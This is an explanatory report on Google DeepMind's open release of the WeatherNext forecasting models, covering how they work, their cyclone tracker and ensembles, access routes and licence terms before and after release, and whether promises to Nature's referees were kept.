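# Google DeepMind's August 2026 open release of WeatherNext: contents, licence and requirements

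## What WeatherNext is and what a weather model needs to run

On 6 August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the code and weights of its WeatherNext models, which forecast the global atmosphere up to 15 days ahead. The release covers WeatherNext 2, a general weather model; WeatherNext Cyclones, a closely related model that hurricane forecasters used live in 2025; and WeatherNext 2-mini, a small version for demonstration and testing. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the accompanying study of the cyclone model by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* the same day.

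Running WeatherNext requires its code, its weights, a recent estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere to start from, and a processor with enough memory for the calculation. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the code combines them with weather data to produce a forecast.

### From an analysis to a 15-day forecast

Conventional forecasts come from numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer solves the physical equations that govern the atmosphere, starting from its current state. An AI model starts from the same state but applies relationships learned from past weather, so it runs much faster. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), calls the two approaches complementary because they make different kinds of error.

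The released models take the current state of the atmosphere from an analysis, which Google defines in its glossary as a "best guess" that blends real-time observations with a physics model. They do not take in readings from weather stations or satellites directly, so every forecast depends on a weather centre first turning those observations into an analysis.

WeatherNext starts from two analyses of the atmosphere six hours apart. For a forecast that begins at 00:00 on Monday, it uses the analyses for 18:00 on Sunday and 00:00 on Monday to predict the atmosphere at 06:00. It then uses the 00:00 analysis and its own 06:00 prediction to predict 12:00. From the third step onward, both inputs are its own earlier predictions. A 15-day forecast takes 60 of these six-hour steps.

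Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, write this loop as a product of probabilities:

p(X¹, …, X⁶⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(X⁶⁰ | X⁵⁹, X⁵⁸)

X⁰ is the newest analysis, X⁻¹ is the one from six hours earlier, and X¹ to X⁶⁰ are the predicted states. The network learns to predict the next state from the previous two, and repeating this step produces the long forecast. Late in training, the researchers also ran the network for up to eight steps in a row and scored it on the average error across all of them, so that it also trained on its own predictions.

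Each state contains about 87 million numbers and covers six hours of forecast. It has 84 values at each of about 1.04 million grid points. Temperature, humidity, three components of wind and the geopotential (in effect, the height at which a given air pressure occurs) are each given at 13 levels between the ground and the stratosphere. The other six values are for the surface, and include the temperature at two metres and the sea-level pressure.

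WeatherNext Cyclones also produces grids that give, for each point, the probability that a cyclone is centred there, and how strong and wide it would be if it were. A separate program, the tracker, turns these grids into storm tracks. None of the cyclone output goes back into the loop. For this reason, one of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected to the manuscript's talk of a "paradigm shift" (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The referee correctly noted that the cyclone part infers a storm's properties from the large-scale weather, and that the storm it describes cannot alter that weather in return. Because the cyclone output stays out of the loop, the network needs no storm observations to start, although the tracker does.

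### Ensembles, checkpoints and grids

Observations cover only part of the atmosphere, and its behaviour is non-linear, so even a very good model cannot produce one exact forecast. A model limited to a single forecast also tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, which blurs its forecasts at longer range. Forecasters therefore prefer an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts, called members, from the same start. If 40 of 50 members show a hurricane reaching an island, the estimated chance is 80%.

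WeatherNext's members differ for two reasons. The program draws 32 new random numbers for each member at each step, which slightly change the network's calculations. It also divides the members among four networks that Google trained separately from different random starting points. Google's live system produced 50 members at a time for cyclones in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

A checkpoint is a file that holds one trained set of weights, so a full ensemble uses four checkpoints. Checkpoints also differ in their cut-off year, the last year of data used in training. A network can be tested fairly only on years after its cut-off, because it was trained on the storms of earlier years. The researchers therefore retrained the model for each evaluation year, using data to the end of 2022 for the 2023 storm forecasts and data to the end of 2023 for the 2024 forecasts.

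Grid resolution is the spacing between the points at which a model represents the atmosphere. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones use a spacing of 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 28 km at the equator. Google's pages round this to figures between 25 and 30 km. WeatherNext 2-mini uses 1 degree, about 111 km, so each of its cells covers as much ground as 16 cells of the larger models.

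Three datasets stand behind the models, two of them from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF):

- ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It supplied most of the training data because it is long and consistent, but it does not appear in real time, so it cannot start a live forecast.
- The HRES analysis, or HRES-fc0, is the opening state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which the centre produces every six hours. Google used it to finish the training, and it is the intended starting point for the released models.
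- IBTrACS is the international archive of past tropical cyclones, with the position, strength and size of nearly 5,000 storms. WeatherNext Cyclones learned its storm output from this archive, and the researchers scored its forecasts against the same records.

### Names for the same models

Google has renamed its weather models more than once, and outside users have added labels of their own.

| Name | What it refers to | Where it appears |
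|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | WeatherNext Graph, which makes one forecast of 10 days | Research paper of 2023 |
| GenCast | WeatherNext Gen, which makes an ensemble in 12-hour steps | Research paper of 2024 |
| Functional generative network (FGN) | The design behind WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones | Research paper of 2025 |
| CycloneCast | WeatherNext Cyclones | First manuscript of the *Nature* paper |
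| FNV3 | WeatherNext Cyclones | Live forecasts of 2025 |
| GDMI | WeatherNext Cyclones after post-processing by the NHC | NHC forecasts and statistics |
| WeatherNext Cyclones Mini | WeatherNext 2-mini | *Nature* paper and file names |

The connection between FNV3, GDMI and WeatherNext Cyclones comes from *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face where an outside developer offers a converted copy of the weights. A *Nature* referee who had independently tested the live forecasts also treated "FNV" and CycloneCast as corresponding models.

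The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's official review of the 2025 season, defines GDMI as the mean of the Google DeepMind ensemble. Large models usually finish too late for the forecast the NHC is about to issue, so the centre normally takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's latest observed position and strength. GDMI scores therefore measure this adjusted output, and someone who runs the published weights will not get identical numbers.

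WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones are easy to confuse because they share a design, but they come from different training runs, and only WeatherNext 2 predicts the wind at 100 metres. Google put WeatherNext 2 into operation in October 2025, late in the hurricane season. Google's short public notice, *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026), credits WeatherNext 2 with the advance in cyclone forecasting, but the *Nature* paper evaluates WeatherNext Cyclones.

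### Why the release drew attention

Interest in the release comes largely from one result reported in the paper's abstract, which the website Human Progress reprints. On storms from 2023 to 2025, WeatherNext Cyclones gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models in forecasting a storm's track, its intensity and the extent of its winds. Its three-day forecast is about as accurate as those models' two-day forecast.

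The main comparisons are with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS), the US regional hurricane model HAFS-A and Google's own GenCast. For track, Alet and colleagues measured how far ahead each model could forecast before its average position error reached 300 km. On the storms of 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead than ENS. ENS itself had improved by about 22 hours on the same measure between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, which is why Google says WeatherNext Cyclones is worth a decade of progress. For intensity, the gain was 40 hours at an average error of 15 knots (28 km/h), but this was relative to HWRF, an older US hurricane model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers chose HWRF because its long record allowed a comparison with past progress.

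The track figure is more reliable than the intensity figure. It compares two ensemble means, and the researchers treated ENS forecasts as available after six hours, although forecasters usually wait twelve. The intensity figure compares an ensemble mean with a single forecast, and averaging alone tends to reduce error. A referee called such comparisons unfair, and the researchers replied that hurricane forecasters make them routinely. WeatherNext Cyclones also had a lower average intensity error than HAFS-A, a more modern regional model, but HAFS-A was the more accurate of the two in individual cases more often for intensity than for track.

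WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity surprisingly well for a model with a 28 km grid. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a ring too narrow for such a grid, so reading the peak wind off the gridded wind field gives too low a number. The model avoids this by predicting the values that IBTrACS records. When the researchers ran two trackers on the same network, the one that used the learned cyclone output gave consistently better intensity forecasts than the one that used the ordinary weather fields. Google DeepMind nevertheless says in its release announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), that it is an open research question how the models are so accurate at this resolution, and it hopes outside researchers will help answer it.

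Forecasting agencies took part in the study as well as using the model. Nine of the paper's 32 authors work at the NHC, the UK Met Office or the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere, a research centre at Colorado State University. Two of them, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, also wrote the NHC's review of 2025 with two colleagues. That review is therefore not fully independent of the paper, though it follows the centre's usual procedure and covers forecasts issued live. The review found GDMI slightly more accurate than the NHC's own Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, while the official forecasts beat most other models. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms, for which GDMI was missing. Up to 6 September 2026, GDMI again had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according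 to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

WeatherNext became known outside meteorology for its forecasts of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Melissa's winds of 160 knots (about 296 km/h) tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. The storm caused 93 deaths across the Caribbean, 45 of them in Jamaica, according to preliminary figures from Reinhart in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. While Melissa was still weak, conventional models disagreed about whether it would hit Haiti as a weak system or strengthen on its way to Jamaica. WeatherNext gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 (the highest category) landfall in Jamaica five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026).

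The NHC describes a larger role for its own forecasters. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of only 40 knots, they predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica, and they gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 strike. Reinhart, a hurricane specialist at the centre, reports that GDMI was the best model for Melissa's track, level with the official forecast or slightly ahead of it. On intensity, however, the official forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead. This is consistent with Google's claim about the fifth day, but it shows that the forecasters improved on the model's intensity guidance. Hogsett says that the AI models identified Melissa's likely track and strength very early, but warns against judging a new tool by a single storm, because the traditional models did better in other cases in 2025.

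## How people could use WeatherNext before August 2026

Before August 2026, anyone could download the weights of Google's older weather models, GraphCast and GenCast. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones ran only on Google's computers. Outsiders could view or download their forecasts and, from November 2025, could apply to run WeatherNext 2 to order in Google's cloud. Google opened the routes in this order:

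| Route | Opened | Who could use it | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast and GenCast on GitHub | 2023 and 2024 | Anyone | Code and weights |
| Earth Engine, BigQuery and Cloud Storage | By December 2024 | People and companies with Google's approval | Finished forecasts as data |
| Weather Lab | June 2025 | The public, with extra functions for chosen testers | Cyclone forecasts on a map, and past forecasts to download |
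| Vertex AI | November 2025 | Google Cloud customers with Google's approval | Forecasts run to order |
| Search, Gemini, Maps and other products | November 2025 | The public | Everyday weather forecasts |

### GraphCast and GenCast: code and weights

Google first published the weights of a weather model in 2023, with GraphCast, and added GenCast in 2024. Both are in one package on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the larger files are in a Google Cloud storage folder. The download was free, though the licence on the weights ruled out commercial use. Google DeepMind supplied seven trained models:

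| Model | Grid | Pressure levels | Years of ERA5 training data | Years of HRES training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 37 | 1979–2017 | None |
| GraphCast_operational | 0.25° | 13 | 1979–2017 | 2016–2021 |
| GraphCast_small | 1° | 13 | 1979–2015 | None |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 13 | 1979–2018 | None |
| GenCast Operational | 0.25° | 13 | 1979–2018 | 2016–2021 |
| GenCast 1p0deg | 1° | 13 | 1979–2018 | None |
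| GenCast Mini | 1° | 13 | 1979–2018 | None |

The two operational versions suit live forecasting because Google finished their training on the real-time HRES analysis. GraphCast_operational also needs no rainfall data to start a forecast. Alet and colleagues explain that rainfall is a total that builds up over time, so it is zero at the start of a forecast.

The package also held code for running and training the models, statistics for scaling the input data, and some sample inputs. Its notebooks, which combine explanations with runnable code, showed users how to make a forecast, measure its error, and calculate which changes to the weights would reduce it, which is the basic step of training. Google did not include the full training data, so anyone who wanted to train a model from scratch had to get ERA5 from ECMWF or from WeatherBench 2, a public collection for testing weather models.

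People could run GenCast Mini in a free session of Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser. It has the same 1-degree grid as GenCast 1p0deg but a coarser internal mesh, the network of points on which it does much of its calculation. Google called GenCast Mini's performance reasonable but warned that it was not representative of the other three GenCast models. To run those, Google explained how to rent a TPU machine or use a graphics processor (GPU) after changing one part of the code.

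Outside groups ran these models themselves. The Colorado State research centre CIRA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, produced GraphCast forecasts twice a day and put them in an open archive. The website weather.us published maps of them. The archive's GraphCast forecasts start in January 2022 because earlier ones would overlap with the model's training years. After finding a fault in its GraphCast set-up, the archive's team regenerated the files itself, whereas only Google could have made such a repair to WeatherNext 2 forecasts.

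### Forecasts as data

People who did not want to run a model could request finished forecasts. Google's *WeatherNext Graph Forecasts*, a catalogue page online by December 2024, lists ten-day forecasts and links to a request form. The forecasts are in Earth Engine, Google's platform for analysing maps and satellite images. Google Cloud (2025) announced on 5 March that its business customers could get forecasts from WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen in Earth Engine or BigQuery, a database service. Companies could check past forecasts against their own records and then use the live ones in daily operations. Carrier, a maker of heating and cooling equipment and one of the first users, planned to use the forecasts in a home energy system that combines a battery with heating and air conditioning.

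Access was at first limited to businesses, but by September 2026 Google was accepting requests from anyone with a Google account, including students and researchers without a paid contract. It usually approved requests within five to seven working days, and one approval covered Earth Engine, BigQuery and Cloud Storage (Google's file storage service).

Google added forecasts from WeatherNext 2 on 17 November 2025, the day it published its launch announcement, *WeatherNext 2*. By June 2026, it was publishing a 64-member ensemble four times a day, about seven and a half hours after each forecast's starting time. Each member covered 15 days in six-hour steps, with 86 values at every grid point, so one complete release held about 343 billion numbers. The archive went back to 2022, and approved users could download its raw files from Cloud Storage. Google cautioned that the live model might not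 match the accuracy of the research model exactly.

For WeatherNext Gen, Google also stored the research model's 2019 forecasts, which supplied the results in the GenCast paper. Researchers could use them to check the published scores without running the model.

Google did not charge for the data but reserved the right to introduce fees with a month's notice. Users could still have to pay for BigQuery, which charges by the amount of data each query reads. *GCP Cost Estimates*, a user's project page, gives the rate as $6.25 per terabyte. A query for one town would therefore be cheap only if it did not read data for the rest of the globe.

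### Terms for recent and older data

Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) placed data for times more than 48 hours in the past under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0. This lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. Stricter terms covered everything newer, including all forecasts of future weather. By September 2026, Google had cut the 48-hour limit to one hour.

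Users could use the newer data freely inside their own organisation, within Google's general rules on prohibited uses, but could share it only in limited ways. A company could publish a product made from the forecasts only if the product served a purpose that the data alone could not, and if nobody could recover the data from it without significant effort or expense. An estimate of tomorrow's electricity demand could qualify, but a coloured map of tomorrow's temperatures could not, because Google treated recoloured, cropped or compressed data as unmodified. If customers could recover the data from a product, the company could supply that product only to known recipients for their own internal use.

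Google also excluded residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Crimea and the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics. Sanctions probably explain much of the list, but not Japan, South Korea or Indonesia, and the terms give no reason for excluding those three. Japan's exclusion is surprising because Google worked on its cyclone model with the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company Weathernews. Those partners presumably had a separate arrangement.

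Google could change or discontinue the recent data at its sole discretion, and it limited its total liability to $500. Anyone who published findings from the data had to add a notice that it was "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". These terms contrast with the March 2025 announcement, in which Google Cloud recommended the live forecasts for companies' ongoing operations. Companies could rely on the forecasts, but at their own risk.

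### Weather Lab

On 12 June 2025, Google DeepMind and Google Research launched Weather Lab, a public website for cyclone forecasts. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the site showed live forecasts from WeatherNext Graph, WeatherNext Gen and a new cyclone model beside those from ECMWF's physics-based models. The cyclone model generated 50 possible versions of each storm, up to 15 days ahead. Visitors could also download more than two years of past forecasts for every ocean basin and score them against what the storms did.

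Live forecasts allowed a stricter test than retrospective ones, because nobody yet knew the outcome. A *Nature* referee independently tested live forecasts from Weather Lab and told Alet and colleagues that the model gave better probabilities than existing models for a storm's intensity and for rapid intensification, a sudden strengthening that is hard to predict.

The terms for recent data also applied to Weather Lab, and Google DeepMind stressed that its forecasts were not official warnings. Some functions were open only to chosen testers. *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025) describes an "expert mode" for storms that have not yet formed. It marks where a cyclone might develop with small circles, each representing a chance of about 2%, or one of 50 ensemble members. Google built it after an NHC forecaster told Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google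 Research, that much of the centre's work concerns this early stage.

### Running the model on Vertex AI

Outsiders could come closest to running WeatherNext 2 through an early access programme on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The programme opened when WeatherNext 2 launched in November 2025. According to Google Cloud's *WeatherNext2 Initial Updates*, instructions for early users from January 2026, customers applied, and Google reviewed their applications and added those it approved to a list of permitted users. Customers paid for the forecasting service and for the GPUs and other cloud resources that each forecast used. Google told them the price of the service only once they were on the list, so nobody could work out the full cost before applying.

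The model started from the HRES analysis by default, but customers could supply a file with a different starting state. Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* suggests using this to test different weather scenarios, to bring in a company's own observations, or to start from GFS, the main US global weather model. A researcher could, for example, warm the sea surface in the starting state and see how the forecast changed. A company would first have to incorporate its observations into an analysis.

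Google's *Working with the model on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists the other settings. Customers chose the number of ensemble members, the forecast length, and whether to use one or all of the four trained networks. They could also ask for hourly steps for some variables, whereas the WeatherNext 2 data in Earth Engine came only in six-hour steps. The results arrived as files in the customer's cloud storage.

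Each member needed its own GPU. The notebook that Google Cloud prepared in January 2026 calculates the total as follows:

GPUs needed = members per network × number of networks

The standard 64-member ensemble, made up of 16 members from each of the four networks, therefore took 64 GPUs. These had to be Nvidia A100 or H100 chips with 80 GB of memory, and a new project's allowance for them was zero until Google raised it. Google warned that if the allowance was too small for the forecast, some jobs would run and others would fail, leaving an incomplete ensemble. Customers could save money by waiting for spare capacity, or pay for a permanent cluster that started each forecast almost at once.

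The notebook fetched the model as a container, a ready-made software package, from a restricted Google registry. Under the conditions that Google still listed in November 2026, customers could not reverse engineer the model, extract any part of it, or use it or its forecasts to develop a competing product. They could train similar models on the forecasts only as part of fine-tuning that Google had authorised. The archive of past forecasts had a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit, so a rival could train a model on those forecasts but not on ones it had paid to generate on Vertex AI.

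### Google's own products

Most people could benefit from WeatherNext through Google's own products, without applying for access or having a cloud account. At the November 2025 launch, Google said it had used WeatherNext technology to improve forecasts in Search, its AI assistant Gemini, its phone app Pixel Weather, and Google Maps Platform's Weather API, which developers use to add forecasts to their own apps. It said Google Maps would follow within weeks.

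Google did not say how much of each forecast came from the model. It said WeatherNext would "help power" the weather information in Maps, so other sources may also have contributed. The accuracy of a forecast in Search is therefore poor evidence of how accurate WeatherNext 2 itself is.

### Forecasting agencies as partners

The NHC had the closest arrangement with Google DeepMind. Meares recounts that DeepMind's Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson showed the cyclone model to the centre's experts in Miami in March 2025. By the time Weather Lab launched in June, the centre's forecasters were seeing its live predictions. The formal agreement became public on 2 July, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Google Team Up to Tackle Hurricanes With AI*. It was a cooperative research and development agreement, which NOAA uses for joint research with private companies.

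Under the agreement, Google supplied cyclone forecasts in near real time and ran Weather Lab. In exchange, NOAA supplied data and the output of its own numerical models, and agreed to evaluate each new version of Google's models. Both were to share the results with the public and other scientists. In describing the agreement, NOAA mentions forecasts and their integration into its computer systems, but not model weights.

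The National Weather Service also shows the forecasts to the centre outside Weather Lab, in an experimental cloud version of AWIPS, the software its forecasters use to view weather data. The centre tested the model before using it for any operational decision, and began using it as guidance during the 2025 season, as forecasters gained experience with it.

CIRA mainly tested the model. Google DeepMind quotes Kate Musgrave, a CIRA research scientist, whose team found it at least as good as the best operational models for track and intensity. Musgrave said at the time that the team still wanted to confirm this with live forecasts from the 2025 season.

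Much less is public about the UK Met Office. Google DeepMind names it among the organisations that helped improve the models, and two Met Office staff, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Google's announcements do not describe what the Met Office received in return.

Norcross, a hurricane specialist at FOX Weather, writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026) that Google "allowed us to run the model on past storms" before the 2025 season, but does not explain how. Norcross also had a small role in designing the public display of the forecasts, and is therefore not a fully independent judge of the model.

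The partners' 50-member forecasts of 2025 had as many members as ECMWF's ensemble. Alet and colleagues explain that the live system produced 16 members from each of the four networks, 64 in all, then kept 13 from each of two networks and 12 from each of the other two. For the larger ensemble of 2026, each network produced another 240 members. The system spread the resulting 1,024 members over 256 TPUs and kept 1,000.

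The larger ensemble helps most with rare events. If a storm has a 1% chance of intensifying rapidly and the members are a fair sample of what could happen, an ensemble of 50 would miss the event about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), while an ensemble of 1,000 would show it in about ten members. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason for the change, with Hurricane Melissa as its example. Extra members do not correct an error that all four networks share. If the networks all produce rapid intensification too rarely, an ensemble of 1,000 will still underestimate its probability, though with less random sampling error.

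### What remained closed

Outsiders had no published way to inspect WeatherNext 2, retrain it or run it offline. Researchers could change the starting data on Vertex AI and study the resulting forecast, but they could not examine the network to find out why the forecast changed. Even the *Nature* referees did not receive the weights. A weather agency could not adapt the model to its own region without Google's permission, or retrain it with an earlier cut-off year to test it on older storms.

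Agencies depended on Google's computers, so they needed an internet connection to receive forecasts and would lose them if Google withdrew the service. The standard terms barred agencies in the excluded countries from using the recent data.

Outsiders who wanted to run a Google weather model themselves had to use GraphCast or GenCast, which were considerably worse than WeatherNext 2. According to Google, WeatherNext 2 ran eight times as fast as WeatherNext Gen, the company's version of GenCast, and beat it on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length tested. A well-funded group could have built its own version of WeatherNext 2 from the 2025 research paper on the design, but would have had to train the networks from scratch.

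## The code: what reviewers were shown and what was published

When Alet and colleagues first submitted their cyclone paper to *Nature*, the referees received only part of the code and none of the weights. The editor and four of the five referees commented on the code, and the researchers promised a full release in their reply. The *Peer Review File* contains the comments and the reply.

### What the referees asked for

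The submitted code showed how to call the forecasting model, prepare the historical storm records and run the tracker. Referee #1 found this "high-level" code helpful for seeing how the model is used, but not for understanding the network's architecture or training. Referee #2 pointed out that nobody could run it independently because it lacked proper installation instructions and a list of hardware and software requirements. The referee suggested uploading a version of the model small enough to run, along with some of its weather output, so that reviewers could try the tracker.

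Referee #3 was more concerned that regional forecasting centres elsewhere would fall behind if the training and evaluation code stayed with Google DeepMind and the NHC. The referee also asked for the exact architecture, the number of parameters and the training time. The researchers added these details to the paper, including that each of the four networks has about 180 million parameters.

Referee #5 considered the code sufficient. It was well documented, and although it was not the complete model, the referee thought someone could conceivably combine it with the public GraphCast code to train and run their own version. An experienced machine-learning group might have managed this, but its model would have had different weights and could not have reproduced the paper's exact forecasts.

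### The promise and the reasons for delay

The researchers replied that during the review they would supply the full code for preparing the cyclone data and running the tracker, with a demonstration of both. On publication, they would release the full inference code, which makes forecasts from trained weights, and a "minimal training pipeline". They also committed to releasing the weights once *Nature* accepted the paper.

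Alet and colleagues gave four reasons for not releasing everything at once. One was that the model had already proved itself in live use, and they added an evaluation of the 2025 season to the paper. Live forecasts are strong evidence of accuracy, but they do not show a referee how the program works or whether the paper describes it correctly. The live forecasts also came from two versions of the tracker. Google replaced the first on 25 September 2025, according to the paper's supplement, so for much of the hurricane season forecasters were not using the tracker that the paper describes.

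The researchers also suggested, less convincingly, that referees use the Vertex AI service to request predictions for any starting state. They offered the service as a source of weather fields, but the paper's main results concern the tracks, strength and size of storms. The service also ran WeatherNext 2, not the cyclone model under review. Google had to approve each user, so an anonymous referee would probably have had to identify themselves to the company whose paper they were reviewing.

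Another reason was that training depends on TPUs and on a larger computing set-up than earlier models needed, so referees could not realistically repeat it. Training each network took about four days and 560 TPU-days of computing, the equivalent of 140 chips running at once. But this explains only why referees could not retrain the model. They could have run it with far less computing. A 15-day forecast takes about a minute on a single TPU, and the outside developer who converted the weights for Hugging Face ran a six-hour step on an ordinary processor in 96 seconds.

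The last reason was that Google DeepMind had rewritten its network code internally to make it easier to extend, and preparing the new version for release was taking a long time. The researchers wanted to do this work during the review. They argued that referees would miss little, because the network was "functionally nearly identical" to the public code for GenCast.

The differences listed in the supplement largely support this. Both models pass information from the grid to a mesh and back, but GenCast refines each forecast step in about 40 passes through its network, while WeatherNext Cyclones needs one. The newer network is also larger, with 24 main layers instead of 16, and leaves out some of GenCast's calculations to save memory. A referee could learn the design from GenCast's code and this list of changes. Running the real model is harder, because the trained weights work only if the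 rebuilt network matches the original in every detail.

In the second round, Referee #3 ran the demonstration notebook on Colab "without any hurdles" and concluded that the tracking and data-handling code worked, but noted that the package still lacked the model's architecture and weights, which would be important for reproducing the results. Referee #2 was pleased with the plan and hoped the full release would come soon. Before publication, the referees could run the tracker, but they could run the model that supplies its input only through Google's own service.

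### What the repository contains

The code appeared on GitHub on 6 August 2026, in the google-deepmind/weathernext repository. In a developer guide from that month, Google lists the repository's contents as model code, trained weights and demonstration notebooks. The weights and some sample data are in a Google Cloud storage folder, as they were for the earlier models.

Besides the new models, the repository covers GraphCast and GenCast, which Google DeepMind first published in the older google-deepmind/graphcast repository. Google recommends WeatherNext 2 for research and for people who run forecasts on their own computers. It keeps the older models available so researchers can compare new results with the original papers.

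Google DeepMind wrote the WeatherNext 2 code in JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. A six-hour forecast step goes through the following stages, which the developer of the Hugging Face version had to reproduce:

1. The program scales the two starting states so that all the variables have a comparable range. It adds the time of day, the time of year and fixed maps, such as the one that separates land from sea.
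2. An encoder transfers this information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points, spread almost evenly over the globe. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and the program splits every triangle into four, six times over (10 × 4⁶ + 2 = 40,962).
3. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, updates each mesh point 24 times. Each time it draws on points up to 32 links away.
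4. A decoder transfers the result back to the grid, and the program adds the predicted change to the latest state.

The random numbers that make ensemble members differ enter through the network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. For a normalised value x, each of these layers calculates:

output = scale(z) × x + offset(z)

Here z stands for the 32 random numbers. The same z applies to the whole globe, so it changes the forecast smoothly from place to place. Alet and colleagues told the referees that adding separate random noise at each point of the input or output instead had tended to leave fine-grained errors in the weather maps.

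Google recommends a Colab notebook as the easiest way to start. Google DeepMind says WeatherNext 2-mini can run there for free on a single TPU. This gives outsiders the small, runnable version that Referee #2 had asked for.

### From a probability map to a storm track

WeatherNext Cyclones produces 16 cyclone grids at every step. One gives the probability of a storm, and the other 15 give its maximum wind, its central pressure, the distance from its centre to its strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions.

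The network learned the probability grid from maps the researchers made from IBTrACS. On these maps, each recorded storm is a smooth hump with a value of 1 at the centre and a width set by a length scale of 120 km. The researchers chose this length so that each hump would cover several grid points without overlapping another storm's. They did not test other lengths, because each test would have meant retraining the model.

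For each ensemble member, the tracker works through these main steps, as far as the supplement and the replies to referees describe them:

1. It starts from the storms that already exist. For past forecasts, it takes their positions from IBTrACS. For live forecasts it uses TCVitals, a real-time record of observed storms, because IBTrACS is not available in time.
2. It searches the probability grid for new storms.
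3. It moves on six hours and looks for each storm close to its previous position. There must be enough probability within a fixed distance of the new position, and a pruning step guards against sudden jumps.
4. It reads the storm's wind, pressure and size at the new centre. As the centre usually lies between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the four points around it, in which nearer points count for more. If the centre is exactly in the middle of points with winds of 96, 98, 102 and 104 knots, the result is 100 knots.
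5. It repeats the process until the end of the forecast and joins the successive centres into a track.

The tracker quickly rules out candidates with a probability value below 0.3. The researchers told Referee #1 that they chose this cut-off by rule of thumb, so users who want to catch weak or doubtful storms may want to try other values.

Step 4 accounts for most of the improvement in the September 2025 upgrade. The first tracker averaged each property over the area where a storm was likely. Each grid point holds the wind distances for a storm centred at exactly that point, so the average mixed values for different storm positions and blurred the storm's size. Reading the values at a single centre made the intensity forecasts noticeably better and the wind distances much better, without any change to the network.

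Referee #1 asked whether a storm's properties might jump from one step to the next, because the network predicts each step's storm without its previous cyclone prediction as input. The researchers replied that forecasters had reported no such jumps in live use, and that frequent jumps in wind speed would have caused many false alarms for rapid intensification, which they did not see. This is reasonable evidence about wind speed but less reassuring about position. According to the supplement, the September upgrade introduced pruning "to address tracker jumps", so the first live version must have had some.

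The formation of new storms has been tested less directly. Referee #3 asked for a separate evaluation of when and where the model forms them. The researchers declined, partly because records of a storm's exact beginning are unreliable, and partly because a model has to predict new storms to score well on their maps of track and wind probabilities. They also reported that some NHC forecasters would like future versions not to rely on the centre's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, so that forecasters could use the model as an independent opinion.

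### Was the promise kept?

Google DeepMind released most of what the researchers had promised on the day the paper appeared.

| Item | Promise to the referees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone data code and tracker | Full code during the review | Referees received both, and the public repository includes the tracker |
| Inference code | Full code on publication | Published |
| Weights | On acceptance | Published on the same day as the paper |
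| Small model | None | Published as WeatherNext 2-mini |
| Training code | A "minimal training pipeline" on publication | Not in Google's list of contents |

It is unclear whether the release includes training code. Google DeepMind's announcement mentions code and weights, and Google's developer guide adds notebooks, but neither mentions a training pipeline. Google DeepMind had explicitly advertised the older repository as having "example code to run and train" GraphCast and GenCast. The repository may still contain some training functions for WeatherNext 2, but anyone planning a project around them would need to check first. Training code matters because Google DeepMind invites people to develop "more specialized, localized models", which usually means training the network further on local data.

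A skilled programmer could write the missing part. The researchers describe the training schedule and the measure of error, called the fair continuous ranked probability score. For each value, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the program compares them with the true value y:

error = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises distance from the truth, and the second rewards a difference between the two forecasts. If the true temperature is 20°C and both forecasts are 22°C, the error is 2. If the forecasts are 21°C and 23°C, their average is the same but the error is 1. The network therefore learns to produce forecasts that vary to reflect the uncertainty, instead of giving the same answer every time.

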